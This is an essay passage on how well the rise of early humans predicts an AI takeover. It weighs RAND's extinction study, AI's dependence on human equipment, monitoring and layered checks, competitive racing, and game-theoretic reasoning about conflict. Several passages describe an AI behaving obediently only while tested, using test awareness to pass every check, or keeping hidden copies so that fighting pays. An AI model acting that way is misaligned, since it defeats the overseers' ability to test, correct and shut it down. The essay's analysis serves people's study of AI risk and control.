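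The shops and cafés offer some evidence about the first outcome, on a tiny scale, but no trial comes close to the third. An AI could also cause enormous harm that it would not itself survive, so its dependence on people protects them only if it wants to survive and plans well enough to realise that it needs them.

### RAND's study of extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation best known for its work on national security, examined whether an AI could kill every human being through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, where he admits that pandemics and nuclear war had seemed more tangible worries to him than AI.

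Their main obstacle was that humans are numerous, adaptable and spread over nearly all the world's land. They thought that even a war using every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors, and that people could retreat to cooler regions if the planet warmed. Disease worried them more, and ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* also summarises the comparison as ranking pandemics above nuclear war and climate change. But a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and some isolated communities might never catch it.

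The researchers concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, gained control of the physical systems that create the threat, got people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept running after society collapsed so that it could find the survivors. This last requirement restates the dependence objection. They judged extinction extremely difficult to cause, but not impossible.

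The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied that this gets the order of events wrong. It argued that an AI would gain control first and could then take as long as it liked to carry out its plans. It added that past genocides show how little technology a ruler needs to destroy a population under their control.

This is a good reply to anyone who takes the RAND study as proof that AI cannot defeat humanity. *Decisive power* doesn't require killing anybody, and an AI could hold it over billions of living people who kept its power stations running. But the reply assumes that the AI has time because it already controls the world, and gaining control is the hardest step. The RAND study is about what an AI would need to destroy people who are still free to resist. Neither the study nor the reply shows how likely an AI is to gain control.

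The study is also less reassuring about disasters short of extinction. According to The Sociable, it concludes that an AI could cause considerable devastation if somebody programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make the decisions. These are mostly human choices, so people can refuse to make them.

### Stones and borrowed equipment

Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that early humans also lacked every tool they later used. Nobody looking at *Australopithecus* could have pointed to its furnace, and demanding to see an AI's factory in advance seems to repeat the mistake of the observer in his story. The reply is right that a mind doesn't need its final tools at the beginning, but early humans did start with hands and with plentiful stones that belonged to nobody. A hominin chased away from one heap by a leopard could find another.

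A mind without a body has to begin with other people's equipment. In one way this is a far better start than hominins had, because the robots, laboratories and power stations already exist, and a program can operate machines in several countries on the same afternoon, whereas a hominin had to walk over to a stone to use it.

But an owner can take equipment back. Luna's shop consists of a lease, a bank card, a telephone and some employees, and Andon Labs could withdraw any of them in a day. No other animal could take away early humans' tools in this way. The robot dog that headed for the other team's table was even easier to stop, because a person could pick it up.

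Equipment would be harder to take back from an AI that ran much of a country's industry. The owners would have to notice that something was wrong, agree on what to do, and accept the loss of whatever the AI was doing for them. Shutting down a power grid that works well under AI control would be harder than closing a shop that loses money, even if the grid's operators had doubts. Owning the equipment therefore protects people most now, while the AI does little that they would miss, and protects them less as they hand over more work.

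## How far does the human case apply to artificial intelligence?

An owner can take back the equipment an AI uses, and a developer can retrain or delete the AI. Gorillas could do nothing like this to the ancestors of humans. Human evolution and AI development also differ in several other ways, some of which make dominance easier for an AI.

| | Early humans | AI | Dominance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
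| Origin | Chance | Deliberate design | Harder, though the abilities come sooner |
| Selection | Survival and breeding | Training scores, then sales | Harder, if the scores reward the right thing |
| Starting knowledge | Little more than other apes had | Much of what people have written | Easier |
| Copying | Many years to raise an adult | Hours | Easier |
| Dependence | Food and materials from nature | Human power stations, chip plants and repairs | Harder, until machines replace the people |
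| Unity | Rival bands | Identical copies, but rival companies | Easier or harder |
| Those it might displace | Animals that could not follow events | People who can | Harder |

*Which AI Risks Matter?* (Campanella, 2024) points out that people design AI, so they can choose what to make and can stop. But they also work hard to make their systems capable, while nobody tried to make early humans good at running the world.

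Natural selection favored traits that helped humans survive and reproduce, while AI training favors behavior that earns a high score, and developers can give high scores for obedience. In this respect, AI development is more like breeding wolves into dogs than like the evolution of apes into humans. But unlike the animals that breeders selected, an AI system may understand that it is being tested, so one that acts obedient only while people are watching can earn the same score as one that is obedient.

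Copying also helps the people who want to keep control of AI. They can put the same model through the same situation a thousand times and see how often it misbehaves, which nobody could do with an early human. If the copies share a weakness, a method that stops one copy may also stop the others.

Humans came to dominate other animals without being united. Rival bands hunted the same mammoths, and their rivalry did not help the mammoths. A world of competing AIs is therefore not automatically safer for people than a world with only one. Unlike mammoths, people could offer one AI an alliance against another, but the AI might eventually gain most from it, as the Spanish did from Tlaxcala's alliance with Cortés against the Aztecs.

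### What people can do that gorillas could not

Developers choose how to train an AI model. They also study its behaviour and can partly read its internal workings, and users decide which accounts and machines it can reach. Gorillas did not control which early humans bred or where they lived, and did not test them for hostility. People can also see that a problem may be coming, discuss it and prepare. They do all this imperfectly, but it is a huge advantage, and it weakens the comparison with gorillas more than any other difference.

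In a 2015 talk quoted by AI Impacts, Bostrom asked why chimpanzees had not flicked humanity's off switch, since they had good reasons to. He explained that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this. That is a fair reply to a plan to unplug a superintelligence once it misbehaves. But AI systems are currently weak, run on human equipment and undergo human tests, and chimpanzees never had a comparable period with humans.

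In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe many ways to use this advantage. Operators can give a system only the access its task requires, install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a set limit, and have simpler, more reliable programs monitor more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to try a system on minor jobs before trusting it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run anything important.

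This works well against a careless machine, but less well against one that behaves well only until it has enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard this as an engineering problem. They think defenders have the advantage because defenders can examine a system's internals and use other AIs to help detect lies.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues disagree in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They value such controls while AI is close to human ability, mainly because the controls give people time to find something better. They compare a more capable AI to a hostile intelligence service. Good passwords are not enough against one, because an agency also has to know whether its own staff are working for the enemy.

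Weak checks can add up to a strong defence against a dangerous AI system, but only if people run enough of them and the checks don't share a blind spot. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of exposing the system, and the checks fail independently. The system passes ten checks with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If a hurried developer runs only three, the probability rises to 34%. The checks would not fail independently if the system could tell when people were testing it, and it might use that ability to pass all ten.

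### What rivalry does to the advantage

Developers may not use their advantage fully if they fear losing to a competitor. According to *Keep the Future Human*, a handful of private companies are racing to build AGI with little regulation, at a time of high tension between countries. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, quotes the physicist Anthony Aguirre's complaint that a few corporations are "rolling the dice with all our future" (Clark 2025, *Import AI 435*).

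Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies in many industries have competed by cutting corners on safety, and that regulation stopped this once companies had to bear the costs of their own accidents. They also think safety can help a company compete. Waymo, which is known for caution, leads in self-driving cars. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

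Narayanan and Kapoor's examples are encouraging, but a car crash is easy to see and to blame on the carmaker. They concede that regulators have done much worse with social media, where it is hard to prove what caused the harm. An AI system that was waiting for its chance to act would be even harder to regulate, because there would be no accidents to learn from until it was too late. They also leave out military AI, where rivalry may be hardest to restrain.

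Governments already describe AI as a contest, or are told that it is one. RAND counts five linked races between nations, including one to develop AGI and another to gain military power from it. The fifth is a race to manage large-scale risks from AI, so RAND treats safety as part of the competition and not only as a burden. But fear of a rival can also make the danger a reason to go faster. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the idea that AI is just another tool, then concludes that the West must not slow its defensive work while its adversaries speed up their offensive work.

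In a 2026 statement reprinted by Clark, senior figures at the competing companies Anthropic, Google and OpenAI warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026), Amodei has since proposed legislation and described steps that Anthropic has taken on its own. This is good evidence that people can see the danger in advance, as gorillas could not, and also evidence that the companies don't expect to deal with it unaided.

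### People equipped with AI

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic objection to the comparison between species. They focus on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, and they think people owe it to technology. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools make them "superintelligent" by comparison. They see AI as another such tool, which makes the people who have it more powerful. They would therefore compare an AI with people who also have AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent.

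This fits much of the evidence on accumulated culture, and it corrects a mistake in the second species argument, which often compares a future AI with people as they are now, as if they would learn nothing from the machines they were building. But Narayanan and Kapoor note an exception in chess, where a person working with a computer can hardly do better than play the computer's moves. They think few important tasks are like this, because superhuman speed seldom matters, and where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build a narrow tool for the fast part. They predict, for example, that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

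Kokotajlo and his colleagues see no reason why the limit of ability should lie at the human level. They point out that forecasting has improved repeatedly within a few decades, as researchers identified unusually good forecasters and learned to combine their estimates. This is a good reply to the claim that people are already near the limit, but it doesn't show how far above them the limit is. The AI Futures Project agrees that forecasting may have less room for improvement than most fields.

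Computer security offers the best evidence that defenders can benefit from the same tools as attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan note in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that automated programs have been finding software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone can download these programs, but they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better and can fix the flaws they find. In December 2026, after AI models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, eight large technology companies and the American government urged a rapid switch to newer standards. Defenders had a chance to move first because the companies that made the discovery told them.

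Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the balance can shift towards attackers for a while, because an attacker can use a new tool immediately but a hospital may take years to replace its computers. They don't expect a smooth transition by default, and they recommend spending more to protect targets such as schools, hospitals and power grids.

The weak point in the argument that people gain power along with their tools is the assumption that the tools will keep serving them. A rifle has no aims of its own, so it only makes the person holding it more dangerous. If an AI had different aims from the defenders who were given it, they would be adding to its strength as well as their own by using it. Aguirre's *Control Inversion*, the essay that Clark discusses, argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to their owners. Defenders could use one AI to watch another, but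 that helps only if at least one of them is trustworthy and people know which.

The argument also fails if people make decisions too slowly. Suppose an AI makes 100 decisions an hour, and a person needs five minutes to check each one. One person can check only 12 an hour, so checking them all takes nine people. A rival that checks none saves nine salaries and never has to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point. They write that requiring human approval for everything usually turns the human into a rubber stamp or loses out to something less safe, so they prefer audits and alarms that bring in a person when necessary. Those are much cheaper, but they work only if they flag the decisions that matter.

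People could also lose control without any AI disobeying them. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes people voluntarily handing over more and more power even after developers have made each system obey its user. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* gives the reason: most decisions will go to whoever makes them better, faster or more cheaply. The same page includes the sensible counterargument that people already own software far superior to them at many tasks and haven't generally lost power by using it. But past software is weaker evidence about systems that would also choose goals, since a program such as a navigation app only plans a route to the destination the driver has chosen.

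Researchers disagree about how quickly this might happen. Narayanan and Kapoor found that courts and hospitals mostly use decades-old statistical methods to make predictions about people, and they expect caution to keep slowing adoption where mistakes have serious consequences. AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users determine the pace, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Asking ChatGPT for a second opinion gives it far less control than letting it run a hospital would. Still, if individual doctors can adopt a system without waiting for their hospital, the hospital's caution offers less protection than it seems to.

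Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Their view describes well what happens while people can still correct their tools. The dispute is over whether people will still be able to correct much more capable systems.

### Would an AI want control?

LeCun thinks the whole debate rests on confusing intelligence with dominance. In a post reported in The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, he wrote that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become its boss. He repeated the argument in India in February 2026. According to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026), he said that people want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige, and that machines will want to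 dominate only if somebody builds that desire into them.

Being intelligent is different from wanting to rule. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans* briefly gives the usual answer to this objection, which is that an AI could seek control as a means to some other goal. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent achieve many kinds of objective. Money is an example because it is useful to both a charity and a gangster.

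This answer applies mainly to systems with large, long-lasting goals, since a system whose only goal is to finish a spreadsheet by noon would gain little from controlling a continent. But human history is also evidence against LeCun's reassurance. The settlers who wiped out the moa hunted them for food and needed no drive to dominate birds.

### When a stronger party avoids a fight

Even an AI that wanted what people have might prefer not to fight them for it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want the same thing and only one can have it. Animals often avoid such conflicts. The Hawk-Dove game, which explains restraint between evenly matched rivals, can also describe unequal rivals.

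Suppose the prize is worth 10 and losing a fight has a payoff of -40. If both sides back down, they share the prize. The table gives the stronger side's average payoff.

| Stronger side's choice | Weaker side fights | Weaker side backs down |
|---|---|---|
| Fight, with a 70% chance of winning | −5 | 10 |
| Fight, with a 90% chance of winning | 5 | 10 |
| Back down | 0 | 5 |

With a 70% chance of winning, the stronger side gets 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 from a fight, so it does better to leave a determined opponent alone. In general, if the prize is worth *V*, defeat costs *C* and the stronger side wins with probability *p*, fighting such an opponent pays only if

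*p* > *C* / (*V* + *C*)

Here the threshold is 80%. A side can be clearly stronger and still have good reason to keep the peace.

Above the threshold, the stronger side does best by fighting, whatever the weaker side does. The weaker side would lose 35 on average by resisting a side with a 90% chance of winning, so it backs down. The stronger side then takes everything without violence, so peace in this game does not guarantee that the weaker side keeps what it needs.

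What an AI stands to gain or lose matters as well as its chances of winning. If it had hidden copies of itself, losing one might do it very little harm. With *C* at 5 instead of 40, the threshold falls from 80% to 33%. A victory that ended all future opposition would also be worth far more than an ordinary prize. But an AI that expected people to find and delete every copy would have an enormous *C*, which is a good reason for people to keep that threat credible.

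Trade can make peace more attractive. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander near their young, and the wolves hunt rodents among the monkeys instead of eating the infants. If cooperation raised the value of a prize from 10 to more than 20, half of it would be worth more to each side than taking the original prize by force. People could also negotiate with AIs, which they cannot do with ants. But the benefit lasts only while the stronger side needs its partner. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work.

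The game doesn't apply if the stronger side never considers the weaker one. People clearing a forest don't think about what they would lose by fighting its beetles. Humans have done much of their harm to other species without considering them, and an AI could harm people in the same way while pursuing an unrelated goal.

### What the analogy is good for

The human case refutes the general rule that a creature's natural equipment limits its power. Some critics therefore go too far when they say we can learn nothing about AI from human evolution because apes did not invent humans. Anyone who thinks an AI cannot matter because it has no body needs a better reason than that rule, such as the AI's dependence on people's hands and machines.

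The human case is a poor basis for estimating the probability of an AI takeover, both because it is a single case and because it covers only part of the question. A takeover roughly requires three things: an AI that could gain control if nobody stopped it, an AI that tries, and people who fail to stop it. Human history bears mainly on the first. Suppose someone raises the probability of the first from 50% to 90% because of that history. If the other two are 5% each, the overall probability rises from about 0.1% to 0.2%. If they are 80% each, it rises from 32% to 58%. Nearly all the difference between those results comes from assumptions about the AI's aims and people's defences, and comparing humans with gorillas provides no evidence about either.

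The analogy also does not show when AI might gain decisive power. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates claims about the direction of AI from claims about its speed and scale, and the human case can support only claims about direction. AI's pace depends on chips, algorithms, money and regulation, none of which affected early humans.
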